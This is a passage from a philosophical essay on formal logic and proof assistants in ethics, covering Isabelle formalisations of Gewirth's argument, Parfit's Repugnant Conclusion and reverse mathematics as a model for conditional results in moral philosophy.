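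Ordinary logic is less useful for showing that moral views conflict. Amara concludes that she and Tom ought to treat the woman, and Tom concludes that they ought to treat the man. If "ought to be done" is just a description, like "takes ten minutes", these conclusions don't contradict each other, even though Amara and Tom can't do both. They contradict each other only if we add the principle that duties never conflict, which is the principle in dispute. Arguments from one duty to another also need a further principle. If someone ought to give, and can give only by cancelling a holiday, we need something like inheritance to conclude that they ought to cancel it. So the reply that moral arguments use ordinary logic works for deriving a verdict from a principle, but much less well for testing principles against each other.

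### Mathematicians disagree about logic too

Early in the twentieth century, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected the general use of *excluded middle*, the law that every statement is either true or false. His followers are called intuitionists. A well-known proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational shows what they object to:

1. The number √2^√2 is either rational or irrational.
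2. If it is rational, it is itself an example.
3. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2. The result is √2², which is 2, so this is an example.
4. Either way, there is an example.

The proof doesn't show which example is right. For an intuitionist, a proof that something exists has to produce it, so step 1 needs its own proof. (Mathematicians have since proved that √2^√2 is irrational.) Like the argument about the miners, this one considers two cases without anyone knowing which one holds.

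Benzmüller and colleagues warn that a single foundation implicitly commits its users to principles such as excluded middle and the axiom of choice. In Lean this commitment is at least visible. Lean derives excluded middle from its form of the axiom of choice, so an intuitionist can look for that axiom in the list of axioms a theorem's proof uses, although some proofs use it unnecessarily.

The dispute does little harm in mathematics because the two sides know exactly how their logics are related. Intuitionistic logic is classical logic without one of its principles, so a classical mathematician accepts any proof that uses only intuitionistic logic. In 1933 Gödel published a translation of classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic, which shows that if classical arithmetic contains a contradiction, so does intuitionistic arithmetic.

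Moral philosophers can copy part of this. Anything provable in Chellas's minimal logic is provable in standard deontic logic, so an argument that needs only the weaker logic should satisfy people who accept either. But Chellas's logic includes inheritance, so actualists would still object, and the many logics of conditional obligation can't all be ranked from weaker to stronger. Disagreements about logic also matter more in practice in ethics than in mathematics. A classical mathematician and an intuitionist get the same answer when they multiply two numbers, but two people who disagree about whether duties can conflict may also disagree about whether I owe one of my friends an apology, even if I chose carefully which promise to break.

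## What happens when a moral argument is put into a proof assistant?

Singer's argument is short enough to check by hand. Longer moral arguments can mix several kinds of "ought" and "must", and a few researchers have written some of these out so that a computer can check them. The most ambitious example is Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts must accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. A proof assistant has confirmed that this conclusion follows from a set of formal premises. However, one of the premises also implies that everyone ought to lack freedom and well-being, and the checks did not reveal this.

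### Building a logic of obligation inside Isabelle

Most of this work uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose built-in logic has no symbol for "ought". Users define one by treating a sentence as a function that takes a possible world and returns "true" or "false":

- "Not p" is true in the worlds where p is false.
- "Possibly p" is true in a world if p is true in some world that is possible from there.
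- "q ought to be the case, given p" is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true.
- A sentence is valid if it is true in every world.

The third definition is Hansson's, and users can replace it with another. Isabelle's existing tools then work on moral arguments without modification. One of them, Sledgehammer, passes a problem to several automatic provers. Another, Nitpick, looks for a *model*, a small collection of worlds in which given statements are all true. It can also look for a *countermodel*, in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false.

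*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework built on this technique. It has three layers: logics of obligation, moral or legal theories written in those logics, and particular cases. If a theory gives a bad verdict on a case, the user can change the theory or the logic it is written in. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the logic is also open to revision.

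### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth was an American philosopher who first set out his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978), according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, work from a summary by the philosopher Deryck Beyleveld:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, which makes me an agent.
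2. My purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
6. So every agent has a right to theirs.

If this argument worked, it would avoid the problem of unproved moral premises, because it doesn't seem to have any. Most philosophers doubt that it works. Even Beyleveld (2012), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges "widespread scepticism".

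Gewirth thought his steps were necessary in the sense that an agent can't deny them from the agent's own point of view. They aren't necessary in the usual sense, since the agent might never have acted. To express this, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the philosopher David Kaplan's notion of *indexical validity*. For example, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. In Kaplan's logic, the truth of a sentence depends on a context (in this case a speaker and the speaker's world) as well as on a possible world. Ordinary validity requires a sentence to be true in every context and at every world, while indexical validity only requires it to be true, in each context, at the speaker's own world. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call indexically valid sentences a priori.

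They also had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- Anyone who is an agent is an agent from every point of view.
- If something is possible, then it ought to be the case, *given that* it is a priori good for someone.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be achievable.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not achievable.

In the formalization's last definition, I have a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with my having it. The formal proof then goes from "my freedom and well-being are a priori good for me" to "I ought to have them", to "they ought to be achievable", to "it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them".

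Isabelle can check the whole proof on an ordinary laptop in less than a second, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. Nitpick found a model with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the premises are true, so they are consistent.

The first version of the file had a fidelity problem much like the one in Hales's proof. According to a comment in the file, the theorem was that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The formal statement was the weaker claim that each agent has this right from their own point of view. An egoist who claims rights without granting any to others could accept this. In April 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a proof of the stronger claim that, from every agent's point of view, every agent has the right. The file now labels the original theorem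 the "weak variant".

### A premise that proves too much

The second added premise has a more serious fault. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller meant it to capture the idea of "seeking the good", and thought it the weakest premise that would do the job. But it has these consequences:

1. For any possible state of affairs p, p ought to be the case, given that p is a priori good for me. (This is the added premise.)
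2. Nothing ought to be the case given a condition that no possible world meets. (This is a theorem of the logic they used.)
3. Whether p is a priori good for me doesn't vary from world to world. So if p were not a priori good for me, no world would meet the condition in line 1, and lines 1 and 2 would contradict each other.
4. So every possible state of affairs is a priori good for me.
5. The condition in line 1 is therefore always met, and anything that is possible but not guaranteed ought to be the case.
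6. It is possible but not guaranteed that I lack freedom and well-being. So I ought to lack them.

The same reasoning shows that I ought to have them. The premises are still consistent because this logic allows two obligations to conflict, which is why Nitpick could find a model.

The formal proof relies on this fault. In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's file, the step showing that my freedom and well-being are a priori good for me cites the added premise and the theorem in line 2, but not the fact that I act for a purpose. The proof therefore omits the part of the argument that Gewirth started from.

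Replacing "given that" with an ordinary "if" repairs the premise: if something is possible and a priori good for someone, then it ought to be the case. The new premise has no consequences for things that aren't good, so line 4 no longer follows. Gewirth's conclusion still follows, by an argument closer to his own. I am an agent from every point of view, so from every point of view I have some purpose, value it and need freedom and well-being to achieve it. My freedom and well-being are therefore a priori good for me.

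### What a critic of Gewirth can still reject

The repaired argument is valid in the chosen logic, but a critic can reject several of its parts, most importantly the meaning of "ought". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the obligation in their added premise instrumental, like the "ought" in "if you want to catch the train, you ought to leave now". Yet the definition of a right uses the same symbol for what other people owe me. If "ought" is instrumental throughout, the conclusion is only that it would serve my purposes if others left me alone, which an egoist can accept. If it is moral throughout, the added premise is a moral premise, so an egoist will reject it, and Gewirth needed an argument with no moral premises.

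The premise about interference is also doubtful. It makes "nobody interferes" equivalent to "achievable", and the proof swaps one for the other. But if an earthquake makes my well-being unachievable, the premise implies that some individual is interfering with me, even if nobody did anything.

A critic can also object to the logic, which comes from Carmo and Jones. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as immune to the known paradoxes of obligation, but its rules lead to the bad advice in Kjos-Hanssen's exam example, that a student who misses an A ought to get a C. The rule most responsible for that result is that an obligation still holds when the options are narrowed. The Gewirth proof uses the same rule to derive an unconditional obligation from a conditional one.

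### The ethics of climate engineering

In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) turned to a public debate, over whether to counter climate change by intervening in the climate on a large scale. They took their arguments from a study by Betz and Cacean for the German research ministry. One is that climate engineering has no safe exit, because stopping it abruptly would bring on catastrophic climate change:

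1. Climate engineering might stop abruptly.
2. If it stops abruptly, there will be a catastrophe.
3. So climate engineering might lead to a catastrophe.
4. So it is wrong.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply line 1, which the original left unstated. Line 3 then follows, but line 4 doesn't. Nitpick found a countermodel in which a catastrophe is possible and climate engineering isn't wrong. The proof succeeded once they added the premise that climate engineering is wrong if it might be catastrophic. This premise contains all the moral content of the argument, and it is far from obvious. If it rests on the principle that nobody should ever risk a catastrophe, that principle might also rule out leaving the climate alone.

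Another argument had a gap that is harder to spot. Its premises are that our institutions might be unable to control risky technologies over long periods, and that if they are unable to, a catastrophe is possible. It concludes that a catastrophe is possible. Strictly, the premises imply only that a catastrophe *might be* possible, and Nitpick again found a countermodel. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller closed the gap by adding to the logic a rule that whatever might be possible is possible.

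Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treated replies in the same way. Defenders of climate engineering point out that cutting emissions is, to some extent, irreversible too. This is meant to count against the claim that irreversible interventions are wrong, but it contradicts that claim only if cutting emissions is not wrong. They had to add that premise before Isabelle could derive a contradiction.

They also used Nitpick to check that each argument's premises were consistent, but the test they printed is too weak. In it, Nitpick searches for a model of the statement "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". That statement is true whenever a premise is false, so contradictory premises would pass. The premises of the argument about stopping abruptly are consistent, though, since they are all true in a single world where climate engineering stops and a catastrophe follows. The Gewirth file uses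 Nitpick correctly, to find a model of all the premises at once.

### Which assumption causes the contradiction?

Proof assistants are perhaps most useful to moral philosophers when several attractive claims conflict. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, formalised a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit about three populations. Everyone in A has a very good life. A+ contains the same number of equally happy people, plus some others whose lives are less good but still worth living. B is as large as A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below that in A. Three claims then seem plausible:

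1. A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
2. B is better than A+, because its average is higher and it is more equal.
3. A is better than B.

Anyone who gives up the third claim can repeat the process until they reach an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. They must then accept what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that this population is better than A.

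Sledgehammer showed that the three claims contradict each other if "at least as good as" is transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). Without that assumption, Nitpick found a model in which all three hold. Some philosophers had already proposed giving up transitivity, but many others think that is too drastic. Parent and Benzmüller found that the contradiction also disappears if transitivity is only weakened, to the principle that a series of strict improvements never leads back to its starting point. A can then be better than B, and B better than A+, as long as A+ is exactly as good as A. Another weakening, which many people might have expected to work, still gives a contradiction.

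It is odd for A to be exactly as good as A+ and yet better than something that is better than A+. The computer can't determine whether that is harder to believe than the repugnant conclusion, but philosophers who want to avoid the conclusion now know they don't have to give up transitivity completely.

Parent and Benzmüller also mention an error that people had missed for decades. In 2013, an automatic prover found that the axioms of Gödel's argument for the existence of God were inconsistent.

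### Wehr's simpler approach

Parent and Benzmüller think that automation makes logical expertise unnecessary for checks like these. That may be true of running the checks, but the Gewirth file shows that reading the premises still takes expertise. Dustin Wehr had already argued for keeping the logic simple, and thought it vital for readers to see easily what a formula means. Wehr's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015), uses little more than the ordinary logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not".

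Wehr's arguments come with a guide that explains in English what each symbol stands for. Wehr labels each premise as a definition, a substantive assumption, a deliberate simplification or a claim that uncontroversial facts would prove. Critics must then make equally specific objections. They can reject an assumption, ask for a claim to be proved, object that the English translation of a formula is misleading, or say that a symbol is too unclear for them to judge the premise. In Wehr's ideal argument, every symbol is clear enough for readers to judge each premise separately.

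The thesis applies this method to assisted suicide in Canada, a murder conviction, and the evidence in 1950 that smoking causes cancer, among other topics. Wehr also tried to argue that Canada should let men who have sex with men give blood. The argument needed the assumption that lifting the ban would not lead many more donors to lie about their risks. Whether donors would lie isn't an obvious question, but Wehr points out that anyone arguing deductively has to consider it. Wehr reports gaining respect for the other side on every issue attempted this way.

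Writing these arguments is slow work, and Wehr named tedium as one of the main obstacles.

### Letting a language model do the translation

Language models could remove much of the tedium of formalizing an argument. Mathematicians call the automatic translation of informal mathematics into formal language *autoformalization*, and *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the idea has uses well beyond mathematics.

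In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a language model to extract moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature. For each dilemma, the model wrote formulas for the situation and for two competing duties. A program called Z3 then checked that the character could fulfil each duty on its own but not both together. Of the 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed.

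Z3 checked the formulas but not whether they matched the novels. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean can give himself up to save an innocent man from prison, or stay free and look after the town that depends on him. If a model writes that he can't do both, Z3 will confirm that he can't, but it can't check whether he could have found someone else to run the town. Z3 also didn't check any moral reasoning. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues later trained a smaller model to argue about the dilemmas, and that model judged its own arguments.

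### Why fidelity is harder in ethics

A successful proof is much weaker evidence of a faithful formalisation in ethics than in mathematics, because people who formalise moral arguments often add premises until the proof succeeds. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do this on principle, since they think a charitable reader should look for a valid version of the argument. Adding premises this way is a reasonable method of finding out what an argument needs to be valid, but a premise chosen because it completes the proof may be quite different from anything the philosopher had in mind.

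Moral philosophers can test their definitions on familiar cases, as mathematicians do. Someone who doubts a premise can use the proof assistant to check whether the premise implies that people ought to lack freedom and well-being, or whether an earthquake counts as interference. These tests work well because nearly everyone agrees on the answers, but someone has to think of the questions.

These tests can't settle what "ought" should mean in Gewirth's argument, because philosophers who understand the argument disagree about that. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis used definitions that specialists had already examined and accepted, whereas LogiKEy offers users several rival definitions of obligation. If two number theorists formalise the same conjecture and their versions aren't equivalent, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, but two philosophers who formalise "everyone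 has a right to freedom and well-being" differently may each have written down exactly what they meant.

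## How much can ethics achieve with conditional results?

Philosophers who disagree about whether a premise is true can still agree about what follows from it. A *conditional result* is a proved statement of the form "if these premises hold, this conclusion follows", with no claim that the premises are true. For example, Parent and Benzmüller found that Parfit's three claims about populations contradict each other if "at least as good as" is transitive. Mathematics has a whole field for such results, and that field is a good standard for judging what ethics has achieved with them.

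### Working backwards from a theorem

Mathematicians usually start from axioms and look for theorems, but in *reverse mathematics* they start from a theorem and look for the axioms it needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) gives an old example from geometry. Given Euclid's other postulates, the parallel postulate implies Pythagoras's theorem and the theorem implies the parallel postulate, so the two are equivalent.

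The rest of geometry is the *base theory* here, and deriving the axiom from the theorem is the *reversal*. The base theory has to be too weak to prove the axiom by itself. Otherwise the equivalence would be trivial, because any two statements that a theory proves are equivalent in that theory.

Harvey Friedman launched the field with a talk in 1974. It deals only with natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, but mathematicians can use these to encode real numbers, continuous functions and a large part of everyday mathematics. The usual base theory, RCA₀, guarantees little more than the sets whose members a computer program could identify. It is the weakest of five main systems, each of which proves more than the one before:

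| System | What it guarantees, roughly | A theorem equivalent to it over RCA₀ |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | Sets that a program can compute | (base theory) |
| WKL₀ | An endless path through every infinite tree of 0s and 1s | Heine–Borel theorem |
| ACA₀ | Every set defined by a condition that generalises only about numbers | Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem |
| ATR₀ | Sets obtained by repeating such definitions along any countable well-ordering | Of any two countable well-orderings, one matches the other or an initial part of it |
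| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Sets defined by a condition that begins "for all sets of numbers" | Every countable abelian group splits into a "divisible" and a "reduced" part |

According to the Heine–Borel theorem, if an infinite list of open intervals covers all the numbers from 0 to 1, then finitely many of those intervals cover them. According to the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, every bounded sequence of real numbers has a subsequence that converges.

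The reversal of Bolzano–Weierstrass uses the fact that no program can work out, for every program, whether it eventually stops. RCA₀ therefore doesn't guarantee a set of all the programs that stop. Adding Bolzano–Weierstrass does:

1. Number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them all side by side. Keep a running total that starts at 0, and whenever program k stops, add 1/2ᵏ to it.
2. The total never falls and never exceeds 1. By Bolzano–Weierstrass, some of its successive values converge to a limit, L. Since the total never falls, all of them do.
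3. To find out whether program 10 ever stops, wait until the total is less than 1/2¹⁰ below L. If program 10 is still running, it will never stop, because stopping would push the total past L.
4. So anyone given L could identify the programs that stop, and the set of those programs exists.

A more general version of the argument produces every set that ACA₀ requires.

### What a doubter learns

Nobody has to believe in the sets that ACA₀ guarantees to check these steps. A mathematician who rejects them learns that Bolzano–Weierstrass has to go too, and one who wants to keep the theorem learns that no weaker axiom will do. Heine–Borel is cheaper. WKL₀ is consistent if RCA₀ is, so anyone who trusts the base theory can add Heine–Borel without any further risk of contradiction. A basic theorem of logic, the compactness theorem, turns out to be equivalent to Heine–Borel, although one is about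 formulas and the other about intervals. (Not everything fits the scheme. A theorem of Frank Ramsey's about colouring pairs of numbers is not equivalent to any of the five systems.)

In *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis*, Eastaugh (2018) imagines a dispute in which such a result is used. Sarah follows Hermann Weyl and accepts a set of numbers only if a condition about numbers defines it, so she accepts ACA₀ but not Π¹₁-CA₀. Rebecca thinks this is too restrictive. She points out that group theorists all believe the theorem about abelian groups and that it implies the axiom Sarah rejects, so Sarah must give up either the theorem or her philosophy.

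Eastaugh doesn't regard this argument as decisive, since Sarah presumably knew that her view would require her to give up some mathematics. But Sarah and Rebecca now agree on what she has to give up, because they share the base theory, classical logic and the translation of the group theorem into formal language. Sarah does need more than ACA₀, because the usual way to show that ACA₀ fails to prove the group theorem is to build a model of ACA₀ in which the theorem is false. Building that model would also prove ACA₀ consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem ACA₀ can't prove its own consistency.

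### Mere addition, with numbers

A well-known conditional result in ethics comes from Parfit's comparisons of populations. A number represents how well a person's life goes, and it is positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is worse than nothing.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 100, and 1 million others at 50 | 150 million | 75 |
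| B | The same 2 million people as in A+, all at 80 | 160 million | 80 |

The argument has three premises, the first two of which are also in the puzzle that Parent and Benzmüller formalised:

1. *Addition*: A+ is at least as good as A.
2. *Levelling*: B is better than A+, because its total and average are higher and it is more equal.
3. *Transitivity*: if x is better than y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is better than z.
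4. So B is better than A.

Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, uses a weaker form of Addition, that A+ is *not worse* than A. The argument then also needs the premise that any two populations can be compared. Someone might think a career as a judge is neither better nor worse than one as a cellist, and still think so after judges get a small pay rise. If A and A+ are incomparable in this way, B can be better than A+ without being better than A.

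The argument can be repeated from B. If we add 2 million people at 40 to B and then bring everyone to 64, the same premises imply that the result is better still. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a fifth. After ten rounds there are about a billion people at 10.7. After twenty there are about a trillion at 1.15, and by Transitivity that world is better than A. The argument thus reaches Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

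Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) reaches the same conclusion in one round. It starts with A again, then raises the original million people to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. This looks better than A, not just no worse, since the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living. The next step puts all 100 million people at 3. Total welfare rises from 200 million to 300 million, the average rises from 2 to 3, and everyone is equal. Huemer calls the conclusion one of the few real theorems in ethics.

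### Who rejects which premise?

The argument needs all three premises, because for each one there is a ranking of populations that satisfies the other two but doesn't put B above A. Philosophers have defended views close to each of these rankings.

Average utilitarians reject Addition, because the average falls from 100 to 75. They can accept Levelling and Transitivity and still rank A above B. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that their view implies a world with one person in constant torture is worse than a world with millions of people whose torture is very slightly milder.

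Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson reject Addition for a different reason. They think a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some critical level. If that level is 60, the million extra people in A+, whose welfare is 50, count as −10 each, or −10 million in total. But 100,000 people with miserable lives at −20 would count as −80 each, or −8 million. So it would be better to add the miserable people than the million at 50, which Arrhenius calls the *Sadistic Conclusion*. Yew-Kwang Ng's proposal that extra lives matter less as the population grows has the same consequence.

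Levelling looks the safest of the premises, because hardly anyone thinks equality is bad in itself. But Parfit suggested in 1986 that the best things in life might disappear over successive rounds. Mozart's music is lost in the first round and Haydn's in the second, until people have only "muzak and potatoes". On this view, no amount of muzak makes up for the loss of Mozart. An extreme version would rank populations by their best lives alone, which satisfies Addition and Transitivity but puts B below A+. The view runs into difficulty because the decline could be very gradual. Arrhenius has shown that if some number of excellent days outweighs any number of dull ones, then at some point in the decline, some number of days outweighs any number of days that are only marginally less good.

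Larry Temkin, Stuart Rachels and Ingmar Persson have argued against Transitivity. A view inspired by Jan Narveson shows how it can fail. Narveson held that one outcome is better than another only if it is better *for* someone. Suppose we also ignore people who exist in only one of the two outcomes. Then A+ is exactly as good as A, because the original million do equally well in both. B is better than A+, because the newcomers gain more than the original people lose. But A is better than B, because the original people lose 20 each and the newcomers don't count.

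Huemer objects that someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. Giving up Transitivity may not even solve the problem. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, also by Arrhenius, derives similar paradoxes about what people ought to *choose*, without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

Huemer, Torbjörn Tännsjö and some others keep all the premises and accept the conclusion. Tännsjö thinks a life barely worth living may not be very different from the life of a normal, fairly privileged person today. If that is right, the trillion people at 1.15 are not as miserable as most readers imagine.

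### Theorems without reversals

Moral philosophers have since proved results that rely on weaker premises. One appears in Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). As Hyde states it in *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*, no ranking of populations by welfare can satisfy a dominance principle, an addition principle and the principle behind Levelling while avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Many people had rejected the addition principle, and in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) Arrhenius replaced it with conditions he considers much more compelling.

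Replacing a disputed premise with a more plausible one helps only if people who rejected the old premise will accept the new one. Huemer's version of the argument, for example, gives the original million people one extra point each, so that everyone has something to gain from the addition. But someone who thinks that adding 99 million people at 1 makes the world much worse has no reason to think that the extra million points make up for it.

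These are real theorems that anyone can check, but unlike the results of reverse mathematics, they hold in only one direction. A mathematician who accepts RCA₀ and Bolzano–Weierstrass has to accept the axiom of ACA₀, whereas someone who accepts that B is better than A doesn't have to accept Addition. Suppose they rank worlds by total welfare, but deduct 60 million from A+ because it is so unequal. Then A+ scores 90 million, A 100 million and B 160 million. On this ranking, Addition is false because A+ is worse than A, but B is still better than A. So the argument shows that Addition can be used to reach the conclusion, but not that the conclusion requires it.

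The closest thing to a reversal in population ethics is a *characterisation*, a proof that exactly one family of theories satisfies a given list of axioms. Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, proves such results for a family that includes several versions of utilitarianism. He works in two frameworks. One records the welfare only of people who exist, and the other also assigns zero welfare to everyone who might have existed but doesn't. The axioms are quite different in the two, so philosophers have to agree on a framework before they can use such a result to compare the drawbacks of their theories.

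The more serious difference from mathematics is that ethics has no base theory with the standing of RCA₀. The obvious candidate in population ethics would include the assumption that some worlds are better than others overall. Huemer makes this assumption explicitly, and admits that Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson reject it. They hold that things are only ever good in some particular way, such as good for someone or good as a pen, so for them "B is better than A" has no clear meaning. Mathematicians don't agree completely on RCA₀ either, since it includes excluded middle, which intuitionists reject. But an intuitionist can say exactly which steps of a proof are unacceptable, while Thomson would already object to the first line of an argument about which worlds are better overall.

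### How much should the conclusion count?

Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers said in a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), that a theory can be minimally adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the field's central goal. They had different reasons for signing. According to *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), which announced the statement online, some of them believe the conclusion, some are unsure but don't think it would matter much if it were true, and others think it makes no sense.

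A reader of the announcement complained that philosophers shouldn't settle questions by something like a petition, and that thirty equally prominent people might have signed the opposite. Dean Spears, one of the 29 signatories, replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint papers are common in fields that inform policy. The complaint is partly fair, because the signatories were not a survey sample. But the statement doesn't need to show that the conclusion is true. Philosophers had often required any theory to avoid the conclusion, and by Sidgwick's fourth condition, disagreement among competent judges is a reason not to treat its falsehood as self-evident.

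Spears had another reason to doubt the test. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson argue that every serious way of ranking populations implies some version of the repugnant conclusion, even average utilitarianism, which seemed to avoid it. Suppose a billion people already exist at a welfare level of −100 and cannot be helped. Adding a million people at 100 raises the average to about −99.8. Adding a trillion people at 1 raises it to about 0.9, so average utilitarians have to prefer the trillion. If every theory implies some version of the conclusion, it gives nobody a reason to choose one theory over another.

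### Mapping a whole debate

Philosophers have dozens of interlocking arguments about population, and an argument map helps keep track of them. Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) influenced many later diagrams of single arguments. In Toulmin's terms, Amara's *claim* is that the woman should get the ventilator, her *data* are the years each patient would gain, and her *warrant*, which connects the data to the claim, is her principle about gaining the most years. The scheme also includes backing for the warrant, qualifications such as "probably", and exceptions. Tom can use it to see where he can object, but not what his objection would commit him to elsewhere.

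Gregor Betz, who worked on the study of climate engineering, developed a theory that covers whole debates. *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods* defines a *dialectical structure* as a set of arguments linked by support and attack. One argument supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion contradicts one of them. A *position* marks every statement in the debate as true or false. It is coherent if it never marks two contradictory statements as true, and never marks all of an argument's premises as true but its conclusion as false.

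Betz (2009), in *On degrees of justification*, measures the support for a claim by the share of coherent positions on which it is true. Suppose the map contains only the mere addition argument, with three premises in general form and the Repugnant Conclusion as its conclusion. There are 16 ways to mark the four statements true or false, and the only incoherent one accepts all three premises and rejects the conclusion. The conclusion is true on 8 of the other 15, so its degree of justification is 8/15, or about 53%. Each premise is true on 7 of the 15, or about 47%. Without the argument, all four statements would be at 50%.

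Huemer's argument replaces Addition with a new premise but keeps the other two, Levelling and Transitivity. Adding it raises the conclusion's score on Betz's measure to 16/29, about 55%, and lowers the scores of Levelling and Transitivity to 13/29, about 45%. So on this measure, an argument both supports its conclusion and counts against its premises.

Betz shows that these degrees behave like probabilities, and recommends believing claims with a high degree because this makes a person's overall position more robust. But the count is a limited measure of truth, because it gives a position that rejects Transitivity the same weight as one that keeps it, and because it depends on which statements and arguments someone has put on the map. Two people may draw different maps of the same text. Sebastian Cacean, Betz's co-author on the climate study, wrote a dissertation on this reliability problem,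 *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures* (2024).

Betz's earlier paper avoids the equal weighting by treating arguments as constraints on how confident a person may be. The probability that a valid argument's conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the three premises must therefore be at least 70% sure of the Repugnant Conclusion. If someone is only 5% sure of the conclusion, their doubts about the premises must add up to at least 95 percentage points, so their confidence in at least one premise can't exceed about 68%.

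### Proof or refutation?

A sceptic can say that conditional results change nobody's mind. Huemer takes the argument as a proof of the Repugnant Conclusion, an average utilitarian takes it as a refutation of Addition, and Temkin takes arguments like it as evidence against Transitivity. All three accept the derivation and can use it to support their own view, so it doesn't seem to favour any of them.

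Huemer agrees that it is sometimes rational to reject a premise just because of what it implies. For example, people know that things move, even if they can't find the mistake in Zeno's arguments that nothing does. But he thinks an intuition is a better candidate for revision if it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, several independent arguments count against it, a known bias could explain it, no other intuition or theory supports it, or the opposite view has a natural explanation. He suspects two biases in this case. People imagine living in each world, and prefer to live in A. They also can't picture a trillion people, so the number of extra lives barely affects their judgement.

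These criteria are sensible, but they don't all favour Huemer. The intuition that A is better than the trillion lives is firm and widely shared, so the first criterion also counts against the premises. The point about large numbers is stronger. It casts more doubt on that intuition than on the premises, since few people need to imagine a trillion of anything to judge whether "better than" is transitive.

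The order in which people judge the steps also matters. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, notes that Parfit wanted readers to judge A+ without considering the rest of the argument. Someone who decides that A+ is worse only after seeing the trillion lives has learnt nothing new about A+. They may still be right to lower their confidence in Addition, as the arithmetic of doubt allows, but they should say that they reject it because of the conclusion rather than claim they always found it implausible.

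The better reply to the sceptic is that it is worth knowing what we must accept or give up to hold a view, and that people can check this. Before Parfit, a philosopher could accept Addition, Levelling and Transitivity and deny the Repugnant Conclusion without noticing any conflict. Sidgwick came close to the Repugnant Conclusion in the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, but Parfit didn't publish the mere addition argument, which takes a few minutes to check, until 1984, more than a century later. For conditional results, ethics seems to have a gap between finding and recognising, much as mathematics does. The no-gap argument doesn't cover these results because, by its standard, a moral argument is good only if its premises are true.

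We can know what each view requires us to accept or give up and still not know which to choose. Sarah can give up the theorem about abelian groups and carry on with the mathematics she accepts, but a government that sets family policy has to act on some view about whether extra people make things better. Whichever view it picks, some critic can point to a theorem and ask whether the government accepts the consequence.

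## What if the concepts change while the argument is being tested?

A conditional result holds only as long as the meanings of its words stay the same. But when people find a problem with an argument, they often change what a word means. Mathematicians do this too, and the best-known study of this is about the word "polyhedron".

### Euler's formula

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) describes an imaginary class arguing about a formula, and gives the real history in the footnotes. The formula, which Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750, is about polyhedra, or solids with flat faces. It is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

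The teacher presents a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. For a cube it runs like this:

1. Imagine a hollow cube of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This leaves 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. So it is enough to show that the flat network gives 1.
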